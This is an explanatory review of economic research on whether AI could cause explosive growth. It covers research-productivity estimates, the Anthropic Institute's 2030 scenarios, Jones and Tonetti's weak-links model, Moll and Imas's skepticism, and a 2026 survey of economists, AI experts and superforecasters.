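The lowest estimate comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort has had to grow much faster than productivity. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that this is partly because researchers' average ability fell as more people went into research. A company could avoid that problem with AI by copying its best model. Chip efficiency has doubled about every 18 months, while the research workforce has grown only a fifth as fast. For software, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that the computing needed for a given AI ability has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown more slowly.

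If the economy-wide figure of one third is right, AI that automated research but not production would not cause an explosion. Trammell and Korinek calculate that it would raise long-run growth by about half. It could still produce a large temporary boost. They estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. At a ratio of one third, a permanent tenfold increase in research effort would eventually raise technology to a little more than twice its level without the increase.

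The case for an explosion in AI itself rests on the much higher ratios for software and chips, which are easier to challenge. Chip designers may have benefited from discoveries in other industries, and improvements in software may come largely from the growing amount of computing available for experiments. If so, crediting all the progress to researchers makes the ratios too high. AI may also need data from real economic activity to keep improving, in which case millions of virtual researchers would soon run short of useful data.

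There may also be a limit to how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. The standard equation assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand or a billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, since extra researchers help only if they can split the work into useful pieces and combine the results. It still says automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. Trammell and Korinek add that this might be less of a problem for AI than for people, because a company can build one larger, well-connected system instead of adding separate minds.

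Short-lived profits could also hold back growth. An inventor earns money only until somebody invents something better, so very fast progress shortens the time each invention is profitable and weakens the incentive to invest. Aghion, Jones and Jones give an example in which partly automating research slows growth for this reason.

*Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, by the research group Forethought, puts the chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50 percent. The chance is about 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. These are rough judgements, but even a group that takes an intelligence explosion seriously is unsure that better software would be enough.

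### Combining the loops

An explosion becomes easier when better technology also raises output, because the extra output pays for more machines to do research. Trammell and Korinek give a condition for the case where AI has fully automated research and the elasticity of substitution in production is one. Growth becomes infinite in finite time if

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} > 1-\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. With Bloom and colleagues' figure of one third, $\alpha$ would have to exceed two thirds, compared with around 40 percent in the United States today. So even the most pessimistic estimate in the table permits an explosion, but only if machines also take over much of production.

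Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extended the analysis to an economy with many research sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Growth explodes if the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough. But the simulation depends on the assumption that those trends reflect research effort, which is also in doubt for the software estimates.

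The simulation also assumes that AI can do all of software research. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI already writes most of the code inside the companies that build it and is on track to automate most of their research within a few years. But writing code is only part of research. Benjamin Jones (2025) shows that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the field's progress.

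### Nordhaus's tests

In work published in 2021, William Nordhaus looked for signs that the economy was approaching a singularity. If it were, machines should be getting better at substituting for workers, growth should be rising, information technology should make up a rapidly growing share of capital, and capital's share of income should be climbing. Trammell and Korinek summarise the results as negative. Capital's share of income may have risen modestly, but other causes can easily explain that. One of the two economists has been updating the analysis to 2025 and reports the same conclusions, along with little sign of explosive growth in the supply chains for robots and computers.

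These results are good evidence that the production loop has not started to accelerate growth. They are much weaker evidence about the research loop, which could run inside a few AI companies for some time before it affected national statistics. Trammell and Korinek say that the theory predicts little warning in economic data. Slow GDP growth therefore would not refute it, and testing it requires measuring the speed of AI research instead.

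A model can show what would cause explosive growth without showing that the cause is likely. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson tentatively estimated a 30 percent chance of explosive growth this century, assuming sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Most of these models are about the long run, but *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out what AI might do to the US economy by 2030. It gives three scenarios (modest, substantial and extreme) and attaches no probabilities to them.

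The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes Korinek as an economist at Anthropic. In *Transformative AI* (2026), a talk at the Bank of England, he listed both the Institute and the University of Virginia as affiliations. Tim Sablik of the Richmond Fed reports that Anthropic had earlier appointed him to its economic advisory council. The paper states that its views are the authors' own, but Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in people's expectations of how powerful AI will be. Korinek also co-wrote the 2023 review, the 18 percent scenario and the simulation with a singularity in six years, so these works are not fully independent of each other.

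The scenarios differ mainly in five inputs.

| Input, for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

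Depending on the scenario, AI performs or helps with 4, 12 or 30 percent of all tasks, which is the product of the first two rows. In these scenarios, AI affects only cognitive work (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employs about 62 percent of workers. AI is therefore involved in nearly half of cognitive work in the extreme scenario.

The productivity calculation is a close relative of Acemoglu's. In the extreme scenario, labour's 60 percent share of income, the 50 percent of tasks affected, the 60 percent rate of use and a gain of 0.8 in logarithms multiply to

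$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.60 \times 0.80 \approx 0.14$$

In the exact solution, TFP is 13.4 percent higher than it would be without AI. The modest scenario's effect on GDP is only slightly larger than Acemoglu's estimate. Much of the difference between a small predicted effect and a huge one therefore comes from the inputs to the same basic method.

| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
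|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the path without AI | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises by much more than TFP because firms invest. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI, and this extra capital accounts for more than half of the extra output. Capital owners get essentially all of the gain. Labour receives 45 percent of a GDP that is 32 percent larger, so its total income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI. People in cognitive jobs lose 31 percent of their combined wages, and other workers gain nearly the same amount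 of money.

These results depend on a large and very rapid increase in capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in what capital earns, which they say requires more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They argue that this is reasonable because investors around the world finance computing and builders can install it in a year or two. If the capital stock rises only 1 percent instead, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent higher than without AI, rather than 32 percent higher, and the average wage is 9 percent lower, rather than 10 percent higher.

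The speed of adoption is an even bigger assumption. The authors estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of tasks, a figure they base on records of how people use Claude and consider conservative. They estimate that people used AI for about a tenth of those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. Reaching 30 percent of all tasks by the start of 2030 would take a twentyfold increase in three and a half years. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so current economic data cannot rule any of them out. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two should show how quickly AI is improving and spreading.

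Growth of 15 percent in this model comes from a large one-time change happening within a few years, and it would fade once AI had taken over the available cognitive work. The growth does not come from a runaway feedback loop. Even in the extreme scenario, AI's effect on research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030.

The effect is so small because of how the model represents research. The share of GDP spent on research follows a preset path, starting at 3.5 percent in 2024, so AI raises research input only as much as it raises GDP. The model also uses Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find. At that rate, an economy with 32 percent more research input would eventually have about 10 percent more ideas, but the gain takes decades to build up. Finally, new ideas in the model do not improve AI. Its improvement comes only from the productivity gain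 chosen for each scenario.

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out both the singularities in Aghion, Jones and Jones's model and the research-driven explosion that Davidson and colleagues describe, and that their figure for research is probably a lower bound. In the same year, Korinek co-authored one model with a singularity in six years and another in which research barely matters by 2030. The models do not contradict each other, since they make different assumptions about whether AI research improves AI, but readers would get very different impressions of what economics predicts depending on which one they saw.

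The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. It assumes that construction, care and transport work stay entirely human and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so this work acts as a weak link. (Jones and Tonetti assume an even lower elasticity.) Like Acemoglu's estimate, the model assumes no further improvement in tasks that machines already did before 2024. Including either kind of progress could raise predicted growth. Other omitted factors could lower it, including catastrophic risks, political conflict, financial crises, and a recession caused by people cutting their spending after losing their jobs.

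The authors also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI could do and how much people would use it, then ran the answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher by 2030. Respondents did not forecast GDP themselves, and the result depends heavily on how the authors turned answers into inputs. People in cognitive jobs expected AI to be capable of 71 percent of such work by 2030 when the estimate was based on a list of eight tasks, but 27 percent when they were asked about their own working hours. Using the 27 percent figure would put the share of all tasks AI can affect at about 17 percent, below even the modest scenario.

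Anthropic's public tool, *What will our economic future look like?*, lets anyone choose the model's inputs. According to the Financial Express, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in Bangkok that, in an internal model, US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI spread through the economy in the coming year. That figure comes from the extreme scenario, while the modest and substantial scenarios give $34.1 trillion and $36.3 trillion. Clark admitted that $44 trillion sounded far-fetched, but said it followed from the technology "continuing to get better". In the model, that level of GDP also requires people to use AI for 60 percent of the work it can do, and investors to supply the capital.

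## Why do many growth economists still expect a slow acceleration?

Charles Jones helped build the 2019 model of full automation and, with Korinek and colleagues, the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. He still thinks AI will probably speed up growth gradually. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), an essay in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, he accepts that machines may eventually do every task people can. He argues that most of the economic gain will arrive late, because output depends on the tasks machines still can't do.

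Computers are one of his main examples. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. *Growth Effects of AI* (Conversable Economist, 2026) suggests that the US economy may have needed all the great inventions of the past 150 years just to keep growing at its usual 2 percent a year.

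Jones has been a paid employee of Anthropic, on leave from Stanford, since 30 June 2026. He finished the essay before the company approached him, according to the Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来*.

### Weak links

Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for the most extreme case. Suppose AI makes the output of some tasks unlimited and leaves all other tasks as they were. If the unlimited tasks account for a share $s$ of GDP today, and the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ is below one, then

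$$\frac{\text{new output}}{\text{old output}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is one, so unlimited output on half of all tasks doubles total output. Unlimited output on 90 percent of tasks multiplies the total by ten, and on 99 percent by a hundred. The largest gains come at the end, because moving from 90 to 99 percent adds ten times as much output as moving from zero to 90 percent.

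| Share of GDP with unlimited output | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. Infinite software would therefore raise GDP by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They also apply the formula to all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, and get a gain of about 18 percent. In a similar calculation in Jones's essay, reported by Conversable Economist, AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent. That result fits an elasticity of about 0.2.

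These gains look tiny partly because the formula leaves out any work that displaced workers do afterwards. In the cognitive example, half the workforce loses its tasks to AI. If those people doubled the amount of other work done, and the number of machines stayed the same, GDP would rise by about 48 percent instead of 18 percent. If all the freed labour and capital could move to other tasks and be equally useful there, unlimited output on half of all tasks would quadruple total output at an elasticity of 0.5, as in the exact calculations that extend Hulten's theorem. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the gain in any given decade lies somewhere between the results for no reallocation and full reallocation.

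The formula also gives a limit on the level of output, but growth depends on how fast the economy gets there. Doubling output over 40 years adds less than 2 percentage points to annual growth, while doubling it over ten years adds about 7. This helps explain how Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* could find growth above 20 percent in the GATE model with only 30 percent of tasks automated. If labour and capital move freely, unlimited output on 30 percent of tasks roughly doubles total output even at an elasticity of 0.5, and an economy that doubles in four years grows at 19 percent a year. Weak links therefore rule out a temporary period of very fast growth only if automation is also slow.

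Jones and Tonetti offer evidence that the elasticity between tasks is low. One survey of estimates of how easily capital replaces labour puts that elasticity at 0.3, and other recent studies put it between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because the published estimates include the effect of machines taking over new tasks.

They also point to what businesses spend on computers. The share of income that goes to information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew rapidly. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, firms would have spent a growing share on it as it got cheaper. This is decent evidence about past computers, which could do only a narrow set of tasks, but an AI that can do many kinds of work might not follow the same pattern.

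### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use the history of automation to set the speed in their forecasts. They split TFP growth into a baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else, and a boost from machines improving faster than people. The boost applies only to the share of income that capital earns. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the annual figures in percent are

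$$1.2 \approx -0.1 + 0.35 \times 3.6$$

Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, and in the baseline estimate, people's improvement contributed nothing to growth. To make this plausible, Jones and Tonetti compare a graduate today with one from 1950. Without a computer, today's graduate would probably not be much better at inverting matrices or writing essays.

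They then estimate that if no task had passed from people to machines after 1950, while existing machines kept improving at the same pace, at least 87 percent of later TFP growth would have disappeared. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon stops helping, because those tasks become so cheap that they account for almost no spending. In this scenario, capital's share of income falls almost to zero by 2023, compared with an actual 42 percent. The loss is smaller in single industries, where most of the data start in 1987: at least 57 percent for motor vehicles, 50 percent for retail and software, and 20 percent for computers.

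Because no official statistics record which tasks machines do, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that each industry has always needed and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. For private business as a whole, the estimated automated share was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. This means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

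Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. In their prompt for the car industry, they tell ChatGPT to consider the "fraction of farms that have automated the task", a phrase apparently left over from the prompt for agriculture.

The estimate that 87 percent of growth would have been lost without new automation is far less certain than it looks, because it depends heavily on ChatGPT's answer for the automation rate and on the elasticity. When Jones and Tonetti halve the automation rate, the lower bound on the machines' lead over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and they give no figure for lost growth. Lost growth is 57 percent at an elasticity of 0.1 and 134 percent at 0.5, and the higher figure would mean that productivity would have fallen without new automation. The broad claim that growth needed machines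 to keep taking on new tasks may still well be right.

The estimates have also changed between drafts. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February 2026 talk, put automation's share of past growth at "around half". The abstract of that month's draft, in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), put machines' annual rate of improvement at least 5 percentage points above people's. The 29 March version, which supplies the figures here, lowers the 5 to 3 for the industries studied and includes the warning "the numbers may change". Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, quotes later figures, including an elasticity of 0.2.

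### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output. They run the model twice and get very different results.

| | AI continues past patterns | AI breaks with the past |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year, as in all private business | 9.5 points a year, as in the computer industry |
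| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | about 6% in 2030, almost 10% in 2040 |
| Outcome | Income 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite income before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

Growth speeds up in both simulations. In the slow one, the change would be hard to see for a generation. The fast one begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, a rate the United States has not sustained since, so the actual economy is already behind that path.

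Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, growth explodes. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year by "introspection". But in the slow simulation, these two futures look the same for about 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures which one was coming.

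Jones and Tonetti also work out the case in between, where the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never gets there. They combine all the feedbacks into one number, $\Phi$, and growth explodes if it is above one. It is 2.06 in the fast simulation and 0.95 in the slow one. Even 0.95 implies growth of 19 percent a year in the distant future. They give a rough way to calculate it from the data:

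$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5\% + 1.43 \times \text{automation rate}}{3\%}$$

With ChatGPT's estimate of a 1.7 percent automation rate, the result is just under one, but at 1.8 percent it would be just over. That tenth of a percentage point determines whether the slow economy ever explodes. It barely affects the forecast for the next few decades, because an economy so close to the threshold takes a very long time to accelerate either way.

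Weak links delay the fast simulation by about 17 years. A simple equation with the same starting growth and feedback would reach infinity in about 23 years, while the full model takes about 40 because people still have to do some essential tasks until near the end. The delay is substantial, but the scenario is hardly slow, since an economy growing at almost 10 percent in 2040 would be unlike anything in US history. Jones's own summary is milder. He writes in the essay that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links, and he expects reality to fall somewhere between acceleration and business as usual.

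### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept more of what AI developers say about the technology than Jones does. In their essay *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, published on 9 September 2026, they write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue. They still call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Imas almost certainly knows what the labs are building, since he is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind.

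Moll and Imas's baseline is growth of 4 to 5 percent a year. That is 2 to 3 points above normal, a boost at least thirty times as large as the one Acemoglu expects. They say that they are not making a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous.

They recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate needed to get there. Doubling income in that time takes only 4.7 percent growth a year. A tenfold rise takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today. A slow start raises the rates required later. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling income in 15 years takes about 6 percent a year for the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise takes almost 25 percent.

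This is a useful check on casual claims about 15 percent growth. It is a weaker argument against such growth, because people judge what is plausible by their experience of an economy that grows at 2 percent. Someone in 1700 would have found the income levels of 2000 just as absurd.

The more substantial part of the case is about assumptions. Moll and Imas agree that even a textbook growth model can produce an explosion, but argue that this needs five things to be true together:

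- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and so causes explosive technological progress.

The assumption about spending applies the weak-links argument to consumers. Benjamin Jones illustrated it with corn in a review that a commenter quotes under *On Not Feeling the AGI*. In 2018 an Illinois farmer used a single combine harvester to harvest 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, but the effect on GDP was modest because corn had become so cheap. Farming used to make up about half of GDP and now makes up a couple of percent.

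In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects AI to shift spending towards what he calls the relational sector, the goods and services that people value partly because a human provided them. If consumers spend the money AI saves them on live performances and personal care, a growing share of the economy will be work that machines can't speed up without spoiling it.

The cyberattack assumption also has a parallel in Jones's essay. Weak links could delay the benefits of AI, but they could also bring some of its dangers forward, because damaging one link can do great harm if output is only as strong as its weakest link. Jones gives the example of somebody using AI to hack the financial system.

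Listing five conditions for double-digit growth makes it sound less likely than it may be. The conditions aren't independent, since an AI that could quickly automate most of the economy would probably be good at research too. A short burst of fast growth also doesn't require all five. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth with almost no contribution from research, so that result depends more on the assumptions about adoption and investment.

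Moll has bet money on his view. In his *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win unless US GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't count. Moll and Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, who bet on fast growth. At those odds, Moll's side makes money on average if the chance of such a year is below 20 percent, as Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) points out. Moll could therefore take the bet without thinking the chance is tiny.

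### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products each have their own speed limit. A lab can release a better model every few months, but the organisations that use it adapt more slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor think a "normal" technology can still be important, and they compare AI with electricity, but they expect AI's effects to unfold over decades. Jones borrows their phrase for his business-as-usual scenario.

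Electricity is the standard precedent for a slow acceleration. Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but electrification took about fifty years to transform factories and cities. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called the electric factory "a long-delayed and far from automatic business".

Slow adoption would add to the delay caused by weak links. Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't include time spent waiting for regulators or retraining, and adding realistic delays would make the already slow acceleration in their simulation even slower.

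The precedent of electrification fits some kinds of AI better than others. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors before they saw much benefit. An AI agent that uses the same software and documents as an employee would require less reorganisation and could help with it. It would still need a licence to practise medicine, or a person to take the blame when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for regulated and risky work, and weaker for a software company using AI for its own research.

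### Objections, and what the economists can reply

Dominic Coey collects several objections to Jones and Tonetti's model in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). He considers the model a sound way to measure past automation, but he sees nothing in it specific to AI and doubts it will change any AI optimist's mind.

One of his objections is that companies will aim their research at the bottlenecks. As other work gets cheaper, the remaining human tasks take a growing share of spending, so the reward for automating them rises. The model doesn't allow for this targeting, because it assumes that new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern.

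Jones and Tonetti's history suggests a reply. Firms have always had good reason to automate expensive labour, and the model assumes that they tend to start there. Yet according to ChatGPT's estimates, the automation rate in private business has stayed at around 2 percent a year since 1950, and slowed slightly after 2000. That rate already includes the effect of any targeting firms managed in the past. The reply is weaker if AI makes targeting much easier, or if the estimates are wrong.

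Coey also proposes treating AI as a new kind of worker. Growth in the model is limited mainly by how slowly the number of people grows, whereas digital workers could multiply as fast as companies bought chips for them. But Jones and Tonetti already let machines replace people completely at any task where machines are cheaper, so digital workers change the result only if they can do tasks that today's machines can't. No number of digital workers could rewire a house, for example. Moll and Imas likewise reject the comparison between AI and a million extra people joining the economy.

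Coey makes a related point that is harder to answer, suggesting that people and AI may do bottleneck tasks together. Jones and Tonetti assume that a machine either takes over a task or doesn't help the person doing it. But an electrician who gets wiring advice from an AI finishes sooner, even though a human still does the job. In the version of the model where some tasks always need people, long-run growth equals the rate at which people improve. If AI raised that rate from 0.5 to 2 percent a year, long-run growth could be four times as fast, even with permanent weak links. Jones and Tonetti have no data on this, since they chose the 0.5 percent themselves.

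Coey's broadest objection is that numbers fitted to past data may stop applying. AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, or choose better experiments, which would change the research equation. The model also treats all ideas as one kind, so AI that improves AI can't advance faster than the rest of the economy. Davidson and colleagues' model partly addresses this by including many research sectors, and it produces a much faster explosion. Coey quotes the economists' saying that it takes a model to beat a model, and concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

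Jones and Tonetti can answer that their fast simulation already treats AI as a break with the past, since it has machines everywhere improve as quickly as computers did. McCluskey thinks even that is too cautious. He heard Jones present a later version whose fastest scenario reaches 13 percent growth by 2040, but he expects at least 30 percent by then. He argues that the historical data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too early to show the effect of AI that can learn many kinds of task.

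McCluskey thinks the model would give something like his own forecast if he put in his own assumptions. He attributes nearly all of the disagreement to when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. He expects this by around 2030, while Jones's slow simulation implies the 2040s or later. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that they think people will probably still do for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten class or rewiring a building under renovation. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks economic growth depends on. After that, he expects energy and other physical limits to be the weak links, and the elasticity between human and machine tasks to stop mattering.

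## What do economists, AI experts and forecasters expect when asked?

The estimates so far come from a few dozen researchers who chose to publish a model or an essay. In March 2026, Ezra Karger of the Chicago Fed, Otto Kuusela of the Forecasting Research Institute and thirteen colleagues surveyed a wider group in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the American public and 38 superforecasters (people with a tested record of unusually accurate predictions). The median forecast in every group was that the US economy would grow by about 2.5 percent a year until 2030. The researchers also asked for forecasts that assumed machines would outperform humans at most tasks by 2030. Even under that assumption, the highest median forecast from any group was growth of 5.3 percent a year, in the late 2040s.

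### Who answered

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the researchers invited economists from three lists: those who write about AI, those who study growth and technology, and famous ones such as Nobel laureates. They aimed for 50 from each list and got 24, 43 and 2, respectively. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary calls the participants "top economists", which somewhat overstates their prominence, although 58 percent had at least 1,000 citations and 37 percent had published in one of the five leading journals. Participants were younger and more often European than the economists on the lists, but reweighting their answers to account for this changed the results little.

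The AI experts were 27 research and engineering staff from companies that build or apply leading models, and 25 researchers from American think tanks. Most of the superforecasters had earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent of a government-run forecasting tournament.

Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted (3 percent) finished the roughly eight-hour survey, although it paid $100 an hour. Peter McCluskey, who answered it as a superforecaster, notes in Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) that the researchers listed 2,209 people in the AI industry and got responses from 30. He suspects that the employees who had seen the least impact from AI were the ones who had time for it. He may be right, but economists who consider AI unimportant also had little reason to spend a day on the survey, which would raise the economists' average forecast of AI's impact.

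The research was funded by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which had earlier published Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth. Two of the survey's authors, Philip Trammell and Basil Halperin, have also worked on the theory of explosive growth. Bias from the funder or the authors would probably have raised the forecasts, but they were low.

### Three scenarios for 2030

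Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, write a literature review as well as a good doctoral student, and unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs, laboratories run partly by AI make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, writes books good enough to win prizes, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

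The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. So a respondent can't explain low growth in the rapid scenario by saying AI would be too expensive to compete with people in 2030.

The average economist gave the slow scenario a 38.6 percent probability, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent. The combined probability of moderate or rapid progress was 61.4 percent among economists, 62 percent among AI experts, 59 percent among the public and 55 percent among superforecasters. O'Neill and colleagues attribute most of the spread in growth estimates to AI researchers expecting AGI while economists do not, but the economists and AI experts who answered this survey had nearly the same expectations for 2030.

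Forecasts varied far more within each group than between groups. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress a chance of 17 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. The AI experts were just as divided. McCluskey's forecast was the most extreme among the superforecasters, with a 3 percent chance of slow progress and a 49 percent chance of rapid progress.

These probabilities need careful interpretation because respondents were predicting which scenario a panel of experts would later pick as the closest match, and they had no option for progress slower than "slow". According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had already revised its report on another survey because of an error in how it handled a question about other people's judgements.

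### The growth forecasts

The table gives each group's median forecast, first based on its members' own views about AI and then assuming the rapid scenario happens. Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, now about 62 percent.

| Group | Growth 2025–2029 | If AI progress is rapid | Growth 2045–2049 | If AI progress is rapid | Participation in 2050 if rapid |
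|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

These economists expect a lot of progress in AI but ordinary economic growth. The two forecasts are consistent because the economists expect even extremely capable AI to add only about one percentage point to growth. Their median forecasts for growth up to 2030 were 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate one and 3.3 percent in the rapid one. Weighting those medians by the scenarios' average probabilities gives 2.5 percent, the same as their overall forecast.

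One percentage point is still much more than Acemoglu expects. Even based on their own views about AI, the economists expect TFP to grow 1.2 percent a year up to 2030 and 1.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, compared with about 1.0 percent now. If AI accounts for the whole increase, its effect is roughly three times Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points at first and more than seven times later.

Respondents were less certain about the rapid scenario than about their ordinary forecasts. For the late 2040s, the typical economist gave an 80 percent range of 1.0 to 7.0 percent growth, and the typical AI expert gave 2.3 to 9.3 percent. The range for labor force participation was also wide. When the researchers combined the economists' ranges, the resulting forecast gave about a one-in-seven chance of participation below 45 percent, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

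*AI's phony war?*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, concludes that economists and technologists mostly agree once both have to forecast, except where it matters most. That fits the table, where economists and AI experts agree about this decade and are 1.8 points apart on the late 2040s under rapid progress. But the agreement may reflect who took part more than what technologists in general expect. McCluskey expected growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make the economy more than 250 times as large. He says his stereotype of an AI expert would have forecast five or ten times as much growth for 2050 as this group did.

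In their written reasons, economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. Others pointed to an ageing population, falling immigration and trade wars, or to the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none has. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles. Some of them also wondered whether US GDP would still be a useful measure if, for instance, a lot of production moved into space.

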